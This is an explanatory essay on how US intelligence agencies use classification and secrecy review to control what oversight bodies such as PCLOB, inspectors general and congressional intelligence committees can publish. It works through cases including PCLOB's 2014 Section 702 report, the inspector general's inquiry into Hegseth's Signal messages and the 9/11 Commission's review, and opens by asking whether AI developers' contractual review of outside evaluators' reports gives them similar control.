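# How overseen agencies control what their overseers can publish, and whether AI developers would do the same

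## What secrecy review is and why oversight reports pass through it

Bodies that oversee intelligence agencies read secret files and write reports based on them. In the United States, they usually have to submit those reports to the agencies before anyone else can read them. The agencies mark the passages that must stay secret, and the overseer publishes the rest. Some AI developers have begun to check outside evaluators' reports in a similar way, under contracts instead of secrecy law. It is an open question whether this gives them the same control over what gets published.

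In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal board that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had a report to publish on Section 702, the part of US surveillance law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Some of what the board wanted to publish was secret, and it had to ask the agencies it had been examining, which owned those secrets, what it could print. An agency that receives another body's document ordinarily just identifies its own secrets and says what has to be removed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *When the Administration Asks Itself to Declassify*, PCLOB also urged the agencies to change their standards for what counted as secret, and in more than 100 specific cases they did. The published report does not mark most of the facts released this way, so a reader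 cannot tell which sentences needed the agencies' permission.

### How a sentence becomes secret

Classification is the official marking of government information as secret because its release could damage national security. Congress has mostly left the rules to the President, and the current ones are in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute (Lauren Harper, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

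Under the order, an official can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, foreign government information, or intelligence sources and methods. The official must also judge that releasing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information is Confidential if damage is expected, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

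Only an original classification authority can make this first decision. The President, the Vice President, an agency head or another designated official gives a person that authority in writing. Anyone with a clearance who quotes, summarises or paraphrases the secret in a new document must carry over its marking, which is called derivative classification. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation* (2013) reported that nearly 60,000 people in that department could do this. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

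The copying rule matters more to an overseer than the original decision does. If a board's lawyer reads a Top Secret memo and describes it in her own words, her description is also Top Secret. The board can rewrite or cut the sentence, but it cannot remove the marking.

Removing the marking requires a declassification review, in which the agencies that own the secret information decide which parts of a document may become public. Prepublication review is narrower. It checks a text, before release, for secrets its author has a duty to protect. The usual example is a retired spy's memoir. Authors take on that duty when they get access, because the order requires anyone who sees classified information to have a clearance, a need to know it and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The two reviews overlap, because an agency has to find its secrets in a draft before it can decide whether to release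 any of them. They differ in that the order's procedures for challenging a classification do not cover documents that an author must submit for prepublication review.

### Why the originating agency decides

The order lets only these people declassify a fact: the official who first classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, and anyone else the head of the originating agency has authorised in writing. This applies even when the fact appears in another body's report, so a board that includes a CIA secret in its own report needs the CIA to declassify it before publication.

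Agencies face the same obstacle with one another. When an agency answering a records request finds another agency's secrets in its files, Obama's order requires it to refer the documents to the originator. The State Department may approve a document for release and the CIA may then overrule it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, and the National Archives must send files in its custody back to the agencies that wrote them, which may then refer portions to other agencies. Agencies refer so many documents that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification and is part of the National Archives, issued the *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) to tell reviewers which historical information they should and should not send to the State Department. Even the President's advisers go through secrecy review. When the President's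 Intelligence Advisory Board and its companion oversight board reported on Section 702, the intelligence agencies declassified some of the secret passages and left others redacted (removed or blacked out).

A few officials can overrule the agency that classified the information. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, can declassify intelligence after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. ISOO's director can require an agency to release information that it classified in breach of the order. A panel of senior officials, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, rules on disputed cases. The Bush administration gave the intelligence agencies a veto over the panel's decisions in 2003, but the order removed it in 2009, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the order came out. An agency head can still appeal to the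 President against a decision by the panel or ISOO's director, and the information stays secret during the appeal. The panel is also slow. Michael Thomas, ISOO's director, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline for its own decision.

Under the order, information that still qualifies as secret should also be released in exceptional cases where the public interest outweighs the need to protect it. The agency's head or a designated senior official decides whether it does, and the provision gives nobody a right to challenge that decision in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) points out that the order does not define "public interest."

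### The ban on hiding wrongdoing

Section 1.7 of Obama's order forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes. It also forbids doing so to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to hold back information that needs no protection. The White House's 1982 order on classified information contained the rule in nearly the same words.

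The words "in order to" make the ban depend on motive. A document that records a crime can properly stay secret if its release would also damage national security. An official who wants to hide the crime, and can describe some genuine damage, can therefore give the same written justification as an honest official. The order provides for sanctions, from a reprimand to removal, against people who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of its terms, but it creates no right that an outsider could enforce against the government.

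These rules still apply. Thomas wrote in August 2026 that the order defines classification, and that month ISOO (2026) issued new procedures for the appeals panel under the order's authority. ISOO was still issuing classification guidance in late September, and its list of notices, with a latest entry of 4 November 2026, shows no amendment to the order or replacement for it.

### The overseers

Each chamber of Congress has an intelligence committee, whose members can see secret material and question the agencies about it. Some of what the committees write is entirely public. For example, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), on 25 years of intelligence reform, is marked "unclassified" throughout. The committees are outside the executive branch and, unlike the other overseers described here, have their own procedures for releasing secrets over a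 President's objection.

PCLOB is part of the executive branch. Its access to classified data has let it expose violations of Section 702, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) explains, though by the time of its 2026 report on the programme the board had only one member and critics disputed its independence. The board's own list, *Oversight Reports*, includes almost every form that a reviewed report can take. The 2023 report on Section 702 is unclassified "to the greatest extent possible". Reports on CIA and National Security Agency activities were published with redactions. A report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats is classified, and the public gets a summary. PCLOB gave the White House, the relevant agencies and Congress a classified version of its 2026 report on Section 702, with "significant additional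 information". Some reports become public only because someone requests them. In the spring of 2017, the journalist Charlie Savage requested a Top Secret PCLOB report from about December 2016. He received a partly redacted copy in October 2018, as he recounted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board releases PPD-28 surveillance report* (2018).

Inspectors general audit and investigate the departments they work in. The Justice Department's inspector general conducted the 2013 audit, which examined how the department handled classification.

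### The agencies' case

The agencies' strongest reason for wanting to read these reports first is that a detail can expose a source without looking like a secret. Suppose a committee writes that an agency learned of a meeting within a day. The sentence names nobody and describes no method. But the people who held the meeting know that only five of them were in the room and that nobody wrote anything down until the following week, so one of the five must have talked. The committee's staff could not have seen the danger because they didn't know those facts, but the officer who runs the source might see it at once.

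Separate reports can also reveal a secret in combination. If one gives the year a collection system started, another the region it covers, and a third the contractor that built it, together they may identify the system even though none of them does alone. Under Obama's order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals a connection that meets the standards for secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal. The agency is better placed than an overseer to know what else is already public, what other overseers have in draft, and what a foreign intelligence service is likely to have worked out.

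Overseers with clearance still do not have access to everything. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General describes further access controls around information tied to certain sources, methods and analytical processes, so a board with full access to one programme may know nothing of a second one that a date or place name in its report would reveal. A board may also not know which of its facts came from foreign governments in confidence, and the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such facts does damage.

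Mistakenly releasing information is harder to reverse than mistakenly withholding it, since withheld information can still be released later. The order allows an agency to reclassify information after an official release only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which is hard to do with anything on the internet. After President Trump said in 2026 that Bill Pulte, an administration official, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official said that doing so carelessly could lose cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*).

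### The conflict of interest

These reasons support letting the agency read the draft more strongly than they support letting it decide what gets published. The agency is the best judge of what harm a sentence could do, but it also has an interest in how the sentence reads, because the report is about the agency. If the overseer has found waste or lawbreaking, an agency with the final say decides how much of the evidence the public will see.

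This matters even when everyone acts in good faith. Explaining how a surveillance programme broke the rules often means revealing how it works, so the passages that most damage the agency's reputation tend to be the ones with the strongest case for secrecy. Reviewers also have an incentive to cut too much, because letting a real secret through may get someone killed, while the public will probably never know that a harmless paragraph was removed. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to change these incentives with financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification marking.

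A dispute from the autumn of 2026 has the same structure, although it concerns a court opinion rather than an overseer's report. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises Section 702 in secret, had issued an opinion whose release was overdue. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senators Wyden and Schiff pressed the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General to declassify it, at a time when Section 702 had lapsed and another decision on its future was near. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the privacy advocate Jake Laperruque (2026) argued that the government had misused its powers under Section 702 and was now breaking the law to keep the court's rebuke from the public. He may be right about the motive, but outsiders have little means of testing the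 charge while the opinion stays secret. The timing also weakens the agencies' point about mistakes that can wait for correction, because an opinion released after Congress has settled the future of Section 702 would come too late to inform that decision.

The 100 or so facts that PCLOB got released in 2014 fit either view of the agencies. The agencies agreed to release a great deal when a board with access to the files asked, which an agency bent on concealment would not do. But they had kept those facts secret until the board asked, and only then decided that the public could have them after all.

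## Who has the final say over each body's report

If the agencies had refused PCLOB's requests in 2014, the board could have argued, complained to Congress or published a less detailed report, but it could not have included the disputed facts. An overseer needs to know before it starts writing who would win such a disagreement, because that determines how hard it can bargain. In the United States, the winner depends on whether the overseer is a board, an inspector general or a congressional committee.

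### PCLOB's duty to publish

PCLOB's statute, 42 U.S.C. 2000ee, requires it to make its reports public "to the greatest extent that is consistent with the protection of classified information" and with other applicable law. This duty is fairly strong, since the board cannot withhold an unclassified finding merely because an agency dislikes it. But it doesn't cover classified material, and nothing in the statute lets the board remove a classification marking. If the National Security Agency insists that a paragraph about one of its programmes is still Secret, the statute requires the board to leave that paragraph out.

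Under the statute, if an agency unreasonably refuses to give the board information, the board reports the refusal to the agency's head, who is supposed to see that the board gets what it asked for. The statute has no similar step for disputes over publication.

The statute also doesn't assign anyone to enforce the duty to publish. The ACLU's *The Trump Administration Is Hiding a Crucial Report on NSA Spying Practices* describes a request for the PCLOB report that Savage was also trying to get. Significant portions of the report were unclassified, so the duty to publish should have covered them, but the public still had to use a records request to get them.

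The board originally sat inside the Executive Office of the President and had members whom the President could remove at will. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and Lanny Davis, a Democratic member, resigned in protest. Later that year Congress passed the present statute, which made the board an independent agency whose members serve fixed terms. The change mattered because a White House that can freely edit a report can remove a passage without claiming that it is secret.

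### A board without a quorum

By statute, the board has five members, no more than three of them from one party, and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump fired all three Democrats: Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. That left one member (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and more than two dozen other organisations warned Congress that the board could not do its work without three active members.

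Felten and LeBlanc sued over the President's power to fire them, but their *Complaint* (2025) tied the case to publication. They argued that the board could not give Congress candid advice if its members feared dismissal for criticising the executive branch or had to submit their views to that branch for "approval, revision, or censorship". In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that both firings were null and void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). About six weeks later, on 1 July, the D.C. Circuit appeals court's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) suspended Walton's order while the government appealed.

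The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, a dispute over the President's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The Supreme Court has since ruled, but PCLOB's future was still undecided in November 2026. On November 13, James (2026) urged the court to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel was considering what *Slaughter* meant for removals at two small government boards, according to Birle (2026) in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

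PCLOB has continued to publish in the meantime, but the six newest reviews on its list all come from its staff and don't have the backing of a quorum of members. They cover matters as sensitive as Section 702 and the FBI's use of open-source information, and at least one, on facial recognition at airports, makes recommendations. By comparison, the board's January 2025 report on foreign extremism was unanimous and contained two recommendations from the board itself.

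A staff report can be as accurate as a board report, but it is weaker in a dispute with an agency. An agency will find it harder to refuse five members from two parties who all want a sentence released than to refuse a staff with one remaining board member, whom the President can try to fire. The public also loses the members' separate statements. LeBlanc published an unclassified statement on XKEYSCORE, a National Security Agency search tool, while the board's own report on the tool was released with redactions. Even when the staff drafted an update on earlier recommendations, Felten and LeBlanc each attached a statement. The three Democrats formed the majority behind the 2023 report on Section 702, and the two Republicans partly dissented. Nobody was left on the board to disagree when the 2026 staff report concluded that recent reforms to the programme are having good effects on privacy.

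Under a notice now at the top of the board's list of reports, any part of an older report that conflicts with an executive order or directive issued since 20 January 2025 is "inoperative and discontinued". It is unclear how this affects factual findings, since a later order can't change whether they were true when the board made them, and the notice may matter only for recommendations. It is still odd for an independent board to publish such a notice, because it ranks the President's orders above conclusions that the board's members had voted for.

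### Inspectors general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 puts an inspector general under the general supervision of the department's head, but as a rule the head may not stop the inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation. The department can comment on a draft report, but the inspector general decides what to do with the comments.

The Inspector General Act does not authorise inspectors general to disclose anything "specifically required by Executive order to be protected from disclosure" for reasons of national security or foreign affairs. It also does not authorise them to disclose information that another law keeps secret or that is part of an open criminal investigation. An inspector general who thinks an agency has classified a document wrongly can say so, and can even write an audit about it, as the Justice Department's did in 2013, but can't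 publish the document.

Except under a special rule for tax returns, nobody may use the Act as a reason to withhold information from Congress or its committees. An inspector general's report on a secret programme may therefore have a full version for members of Congress and a redacted one for the public. An inspector general who finds a particularly serious or flagrant problem reports it to the head of the department, who must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments.

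Some agency heads can stop an inquiry before it produces a report, which gives them more control than redaction does. The Secretary of Defense can do this when an audit or investigation requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, or certain other secrets, if the Secretary judges it necessary for national security. The heads of the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments have similar powers, as do the directors of the CIA and of National Intelligence.

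Congress requires agency heads who stop an inspector general's inquiry to explain why. If the Secretary of Defense stops one, the inspector general has 30 days to tell the armed services committees and several others, and the Secretary then has 30 days to give them reasons. The CIA's director must explain a similar decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. These rules make it hard to stop an inquiry without Congress noticing, but they don't require anyone to tell the public.

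Presidents can also replace inspectors general. According to Hendrix, the Trump administration dismissed inspectors general across federal agencies in early 2025. The Pentagon's office had an acting head, Steven Stebbins, when it took on the most prominent inquiry of that year.

### When the person examined decides what is secret

On 15 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, used his own phone to send details of US strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, about two hours before the strikes began. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist from *The Atlantic* who was there by mistake. The chairman and the senior minority member of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Stebbins to investigate, including whether anyone had moved classified information onto an unclassified system.

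Much of the evidence suggested that the message contained classified information. The DoD Inspector General (2025) traced it to an email, marked Secret and closed to foreign nationals, that the head of US Central Command had sent the evening before. The aircraft and times matched, and both texts included the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security). Central Command's classification guide classifies aircraft movements as Secret. A month after the strikes, a Central Command official told the investigators that the information was still classified and that, to the command's knowledge, nobody had asked to declassify it.

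Hegseth refused an interview and sent a written statement in July. He wrote that, as an original classification authority, he had picked out general details which "in my sole discretion" were either unclassified or safe to declassify. He also complained about press reports that the office had already found classified information in the chat. He wrote that it would be "incredibly irresponsible" for the office to reach any conclusion on that point before it had a statement from the original classification authority, meaning himself.

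The inspector general accepted the main legal point, which is that the Secretary is the Pentagon's head original classification authority. His decisions supersede those of every other such authority, including the commander who sent the email, and only the President can override them. The inspector general therefore concluded that the Secretary sent "sensitive, nonpublic, operational information that he determined did not ...". OPB's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025) pointed out that the report does not determine whether he had declassified the details by the time he shared them.

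The report lists four ways to declassify information under Obama's order and the Pentagon's manual. The official who classifies something can set a date or event for its release; most material becomes public automatically after 25 years unless someone acts to prevent it; an outsider can request a review; and departments can systematically review the records they hold. The inspector general notes that neither document identifies any other method, and that the manual requires a declassification marking before anyone handles the information as unclassified. A decision the Secretary made in his head before typing a message is hard to fit into any of the four. His defenders could reply that the order gives the power to a person and does not say that missing paperwork cancels the decision. The inspector general did not choose between these readings.

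Hegseth had no more power to declassify a CIA secret than a member of PCLOB does. He stressed in his statement that he had left out any intelligence that might have come from agencies outside the Pentagon.

The inspector general relied instead on rules that apply whether or not information is classified. A Pentagon instruction bans using personal devices and unapproved apps for "nonpublic" information, meaning anything the department has not cleared for release. Federal law requires officials who do government business on a private account to forward a copy of the record to an official account within 20 days. Stebbins's office found that Hegseth had broken both rules and that his message had created a risk to the mission and to US pilots. According to OPB, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said the findings absolved Hegseth. That would have been much harder to say if the office had found that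 he leaked classified information.

The department had little success in changing the text. The inspector general circulated a draft in August. In late September a deputy general counsel sent back an unsigned statement that blamed the missing records partly on Hegseth's travel schedule and questioned the reliability of *The Atlantic*'s transcript. No documents came with the statement, so the office printed it at the back of the report instead of in the body.

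The department was better at withholding evidence. It refused to hand over Hegseth's phone or a fuller record of the chat that the White House had compiled, saying the Pentagon had not created that record. The inspector general's office had to work from the transcript in *The Atlantic*, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. The magazine had held back the details of the strikes until several senior officials said publicly that nothing in the chat was classified. Because the central document was already public, neither the inspector general nor anyone reviewing the report had to decide whether to release it.

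*Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use* (McBrien, 2025) recorded that the report released on 4 December showed Hegseth's message in full but almost nothing of Central Command's email. Even the list of the email's details, set out for comparison with the chat, is redacted. Readers can therefore check the message only against the inspector general's description of the email. Under Obama's order, Central Command and the officials above it could release the redacted lines, and Hegseth was the highest of those officials below the President. Whether or not he used it, he had the authority to decide how much of the evidence against him the public would see.

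He might also have been able to stop the inquiry at the start, since it required access to the plans for a military operation. But he would then have had to explain the decision to the Senate Armed Services Committee, among others, and its two leaders had asked for the inquiry. That may have been the inspector general's best protection.

### Committees of Congress

Congress is the only one of these overseers that claims the power to publish secrets itself. Obama's order instructs the executive branch, and the two chambers do not regard themselves as bound by it. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and its Speech or Debate Clause prevents prosecutors and courts from holding members to account for what they do as legislators. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected a senator who had read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history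 of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Court also held that the clause did not protect his arrangement to have a private press publish them. A member who reveals a secret is therefore much safer legally when doing so in the chamber's own proceedings.

In the resolution that created its intelligence committee, the Senate claimed the final say over what the committee publishes. The resolution, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*, lets the committee publish any information it holds once it decides that doing so would serve the public interest. If the executive branch wants classified material kept secret, the President has five days to object, and the full Senate can then decide. The House has a similar rule for its intelligence committee.

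To object to the Senate committee disclosing information, the President must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. A letter from the CIA director is not enough. An agency reviewer can keep a paragraph out of a PCLOB report, whereas the Senate committee can insist that the President take responsibility for the refusal.

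Obama's order calls for a nondisclosure agreement, while the Senate's resolution requires the committee's staff to swear to follow the Senate's rules. The staff also need a security clearance, but the committee decides whether they have the right one, after consulting the intelligence agencies. Under the resolution, the staff owe their duty of secrecy to the Senate, which may decide to publish.

The power belongs to the committee and the full Senate, not to individual members. The resolution forbids a senator on the committee to disclose such information before the committee has voted, so a minority that believes an agency is hiding wrongdoing cannot use the procedure without winning over some of the majority. Publication by the Senate also would not declassify anything within the executive branch. Under Obama's order, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information,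 so officials might have to keep protecting a fact that anyone could read in a Senate report.

Committees usually send their drafts to the agencies for declassification anyway, because they need documents and briefings from those agencies for their next inquiry and, like any other overseer, have reason to worry about accidentally exposing a source. But they have more bargaining power than PCLOB or an inspector general, because the agency cannot be certain that its refusal will prevent publication.

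| Body | Who may redact | On what grounds | Who hears a dispute | Is there a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | The agencies that own the secrets | Classification, or another law that bars disclosure | The board's statute names nobody. The board can appeal to the agency's head, bring a formal classification challenge that may reach the interagency appeals panel, or ask the President to step in | None for the agencies' review |
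| Inspectors general | The agencies that own the secrets. Some department heads can also stop the inquiry | Classification, another law that bars disclosure, or an open criminal investigation | The same officials and panel as for PCLOB. Congress can see the full report but does not rule on the redactions | None for the agencies' review. A final report with recommendations must go online within three days, without its secrets. At the Pentagon, the inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress about a stopped inquiry |
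| Congressional intelligence committees | The committee, usually after the agencies have proposed redactions | The committee's view of the public interest, or a presidential objection that the chamber upholds | The full Senate or House | The President has five days to object. In the Senate, a vote normally follows within nine days of session after the committee refers the matter |

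## Writing a report that can be released

PCLOB and the inspectors general cannot threaten to publish over an agency's objection, as a Senate committee can, so their best chance of getting secret material to the public comes while they are still writing. They can write an unclassified report and put the secrets in an annex for readers with clearances. They can write a single classified report and let the agencies redact it. Or they can ask the agencies, before the report is complete, to declassify the particular facts the public would need.

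### A public report with a secret annex

A classified annex causes the least conflict with the agencies. The author writes the public text from unclassified material, so reviewers find little to remove and readers get continuous text instead of redacted passages. Members of Congress and cleared officials can read the full evidence in the annex.

The drawback is that the public may get a report's conclusions without the evidence for them. Suppose a board reports that a surveillance programme helped to stop five attacks, and describes the attacks only in the annex. An outsider can't check whether the police would have caught the plotters anyway, or whether all five plots were serious. The PCLOB staff's favourable 2026 report on Section 702 has some of this weakness, because nobody outside government can tell how far its conclusions rest on the additional information in the classified version.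 PCLOB also reviewed what it describes only as "one CIA counterterrorism activity", and the public got a redacted set of staff recommendations.

An annex also eases the pressure on the agency to justify its secrecy. Once both sides have agreed to put the secrets there, nobody has to ask whether each one still needs to be secret, and they can stay there for decades. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001, won access to the President's Daily Briefs, the intelligence summaries that the CIA prepares for the President. Its chairman and vice chairman, Kean and Hamilton (2003), wrote in *9/11 Panel* that this would "put speculation to rest". The commission condensed three years of briefs that mentioned al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden or Afghanistan into a 7,000-word summary. The summary held secret evidence for a public conclusion, though it wasn't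 formally an annex.

The commission had no power to declassify it. President Biden directed its release in 2021, but the agencies were still reviewing it in February 2026, according to *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), a post by the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which advises the government on such releases. More than 1,000 pages of interview transcripts are also still classified. The commission's public report included excerpts from some of the briefs, as Government Executive's *9/11 commission sets precedent for executive privilege challenges* (2004) noted, but readers can't check whether those excerpts are representative of the evidence.

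### Redacting a finished report

A classified report released with redactions keeps the evidence and the argument together. Readers with security clearances see everything the author wrote. The public can usually see where text was removed and can press for its release later.

The method works badly when the author has mixed secret and public facts in the same sentences. Removing a sentence to protect a secret may then also remove a step in the argument. The agency also reads each fact next to the criticism it supports. By then the overseer has finished its work and wants to publish, so it is poorly placed to hold out for a disputed paragraph.

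The 9/11 Commission's staff completed a separate study of the four hijacked flights and aviation security in August 2004, the month the commission closed. The government released it in January 2005, after the presidential election, with heavy redactions. RCFP's *911 Commission's Aviation Report Re-Released, with Fewer Redactions* (2005) credits continuing pressure from the commission for a second review, which produced a fuller version that September. The new version included information that the first review had withheld: officials had received warnings as early as 1998 that terrorists might hijack an airliner and "slam it into a U.S. landmark".

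Journalists could not have forced a release with an ordinary records request. The National Archives' *Release of 9/11 Commission Staff Monograph After Second Review* (2005) explains that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover the commission's records because the commission belonged to the legislative branch.

### PCLOB's requests in 2014

PCLOB's July 2014 report on the Section 702 programme is the best example of asking early. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about this secret programme and another, the bulk collection of telephone records. A bipartisan group of senators asked the board for an unclassified report on both, and the board decided to write two reports. Most of what the agencies declassified after the leaks concerned the telephone records programme, so the board had less public material on Section 702 and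 expected to need a classified annex.

Instead, the staff asked the agencies to declassify more facts for the report. They had already read the secret files, so they knew what to ask for and could explain why the public needed it. David Medine, the board's chairman, said the aim was to put the programme in context and clear up "some public misconceptions". Secrecy News (2014) reported that the agencies granted more than 90% of the requests. That released over 100 facts, and the board no longer needed the annex.

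The resulting report, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), gave the public a fairly detailed description of the programme. It explains, for example, that the NSA receives everything the government collects from internet companies under the part of the programme called PRISM, that the CIA and FBI each receive a selected portion, and that PRISM does not include telephone calls. These details may or may not have been newly released. Secrecy News obtained a partial list of the newly released facts, compiled by someone who took part in the process.

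The agencies decided which facts the board could publish before it finished the report, so they made those decisions without having read its conclusions. The separation was not perfect, since the board also presented its preliminary recommendations to senior White House staff. It later sent the whole draft to the intelligence agencies for classification review and considered their comments on the draft's accuracy. According to the published report, none of the resulting changes "affected the Board's substantive analysis and recommendations".

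This is a materiality statement, in which an overseer says publicly whether the text removed in review mattered to its conclusions. It is reassuring about the final review, but it doesn't cover the requests the agencies had already refused.

The agencies had several reasons to agree. Snowden's documents had already made related details public, so secrecy protected less and made it harder for officials to correct mistakes in the press. The Director of National Intelligence and other senior officials had endorsed releasing more about surveillance. "A lot of political wind was at our back," Peter Winn, the board's acting general counsel, told Secrecy News. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the agencies could not easily ignore a request from another part of the executive branch, and could grant it without appearing to give in to Congress or a hostile outsider. It also accepts that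 nobody can separate the effect of the board's method from that of the leaks.

The board's conclusions probably helped too. It found the programme valuable and saw no evidence of intentional abuse, although it raised privacy concerns about the collection and searching of Americans' communications. Officials who expected such findings had good reason to want the public to understand how the programme worked. The case is therefore much weaker evidence that an agency would release facts showing it had broken the law.

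The 90% figure doesn't measure the importance of what was withheld. If each request covered one fact, the agencies refused about ten, and any of those could have mattered more than the hundred they released. The figure also depends on what the staff chose to ask for, since a board that avoids hopeless requests will have a high success rate even if the agencies are not especially generous.

Sharon Bradford Franklin, then the board's executive director, called the process "a model". But the board's next large project relied on separate public and secret documents. In 2015 it announced a general public report on Executive Order 12333, which governs much of US intelligence collection, along with detailed studies of particular CIA and NSA activities. The public eventually received redacted versions of some of those studies.

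### The 9/11 Commission's review

The 9/11 Commission also started clearing text early, but it submitted drafts of its findings instead of lists of facts. The main sources for the terms of the final review are press reports and the people who ran the commission's staff. According to Fox News' *White House to Vet Commission Report* in April 2004, US law required the White House to review the report before publication, and specialists from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies would look for secrets under White House supervision. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chairman, called declassification one of the big remaining obstacles but promised, "We're not going to let them distort our report."

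Ernest May, a historian and the commission's senior adviser, described the review in History News Network's *When Government Writes History*. The agencies sent teams to read the text in the commission's secure office. To object to a passage, they had to argue that its specific words would endanger national security or reveal intelligence sources and methods. The commission could usually cite a secret document without revealing its contents, because identifying details such as the author and recipient are seldom classified. For example, a footnote could cite a Top Secret memo from Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, to George Tenet, the CIA director, as "Clarke to Tenet", so that later researchers would know what to request.

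By then the agencies had cleared much of the material. The staff had issued 17 interim reports during the investigation, according to the New York Review of Books, and had read them out at public hearings. May thought clearing these reports one at a time had helped the commission avoid long disputes over the final text. An agency would have struggled to call a sentence secret in July after approving it for a hearing in the spring.

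Timing helped as well. Thomas Kean, the chairman, told reporters that nobody wanted the report "sitting around Washington during the election period" while pieces of it leaked. The commission published it on 22 July 2004, with the agreement of all ten members. The same staff wrote the study of the hijacked flights, but it went into review as the commission was closing, with no launch date and no sitting commissioners to support it. That may explain much of the difference, though the aviation material may also have been more sensitive.

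May believed that the commission had given up little. The negotiations occasionally made the narrative vaguer to protect a human source or an interception method, but as far as he knew they never changed a statement about a policy debate inside the government. "Where we dug in our heels, we won," he wrote. The exception was CIA prisoners whose capture the government had not officially acknowledged. The agency refused to let the report name them, and the commission withheld about twenty names that had already appeared in the news. May thought the commission could have won on this too, but it chose not to try.

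Submitting drafts also gave the White House a chance to dispute the findings. Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director, recalled in the Miller Center's *Philip Zelikow Oral History Part II* that Vice President Cheney personally tried to change two staff statements when the White House first saw their contents. One concerned who had authorised the military to shoot down hijacked planes, and the other whether Iraq had been involved in the attacks. By Zelikow's account, neither dispute was about protecting secrets. The staff kept its finding that Iraq and al-Qaeda had no "collaborative operational relationship". An overseer that asks only for individual facts, as PCLOB first did, gives officials less to dispute.

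### What overseers leave out

Investigators can still censor themselves under all three methods. Suppose an investigator finds that analysts searched for Americans' messages 4,000 times in a year without the required approval. She knows that the agency has never released such a figure, so she writes that analysts did this "on a number of occasions". The agency approves the sentence unchanged. A count of redactions won't reveal that the most important number was left out. For the same reason, an unclassified report can omit a great deal without containing any redactions.

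The 9/11 Commission's report left out at least one subject without marking the omission. Zelikow said the White House asked the staff not to describe in any detail its plans for keeping the government running in an emergency. The staff agreed, and later briefed officials privately on what they had learned. However, the omission was voluntary, and the reasons for secrecy were strong.

An omission is harder to interpret when nobody involved has explained it. The blog post *In Advance of USA Freedom and CISA Fights, PCLOB Pretends Section 702* (emptywheel, 2014) accused the board of pretending that the programme had no role in cybersecurity. If the board did leave something out, the agencies may have refused to release it, or the staff may never have asked them to. The board may also have considered the subject outside its job of reviewing counterterrorism.

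Other pressures can soften a report in the same way. At least half of the 9/11 Commission's professional staff had come from national security agencies or the congressional intelligence committees. May wrote that some expected to return to those agencies. He also wrote that praise, not all of it deserved, was added during drafting to balance criticism of the agencies. Commissioners from each party also had the staff remove judgments about Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Zelikow came to think that the report lost little as a result, because the facts stayed in and other writers could interpret them.

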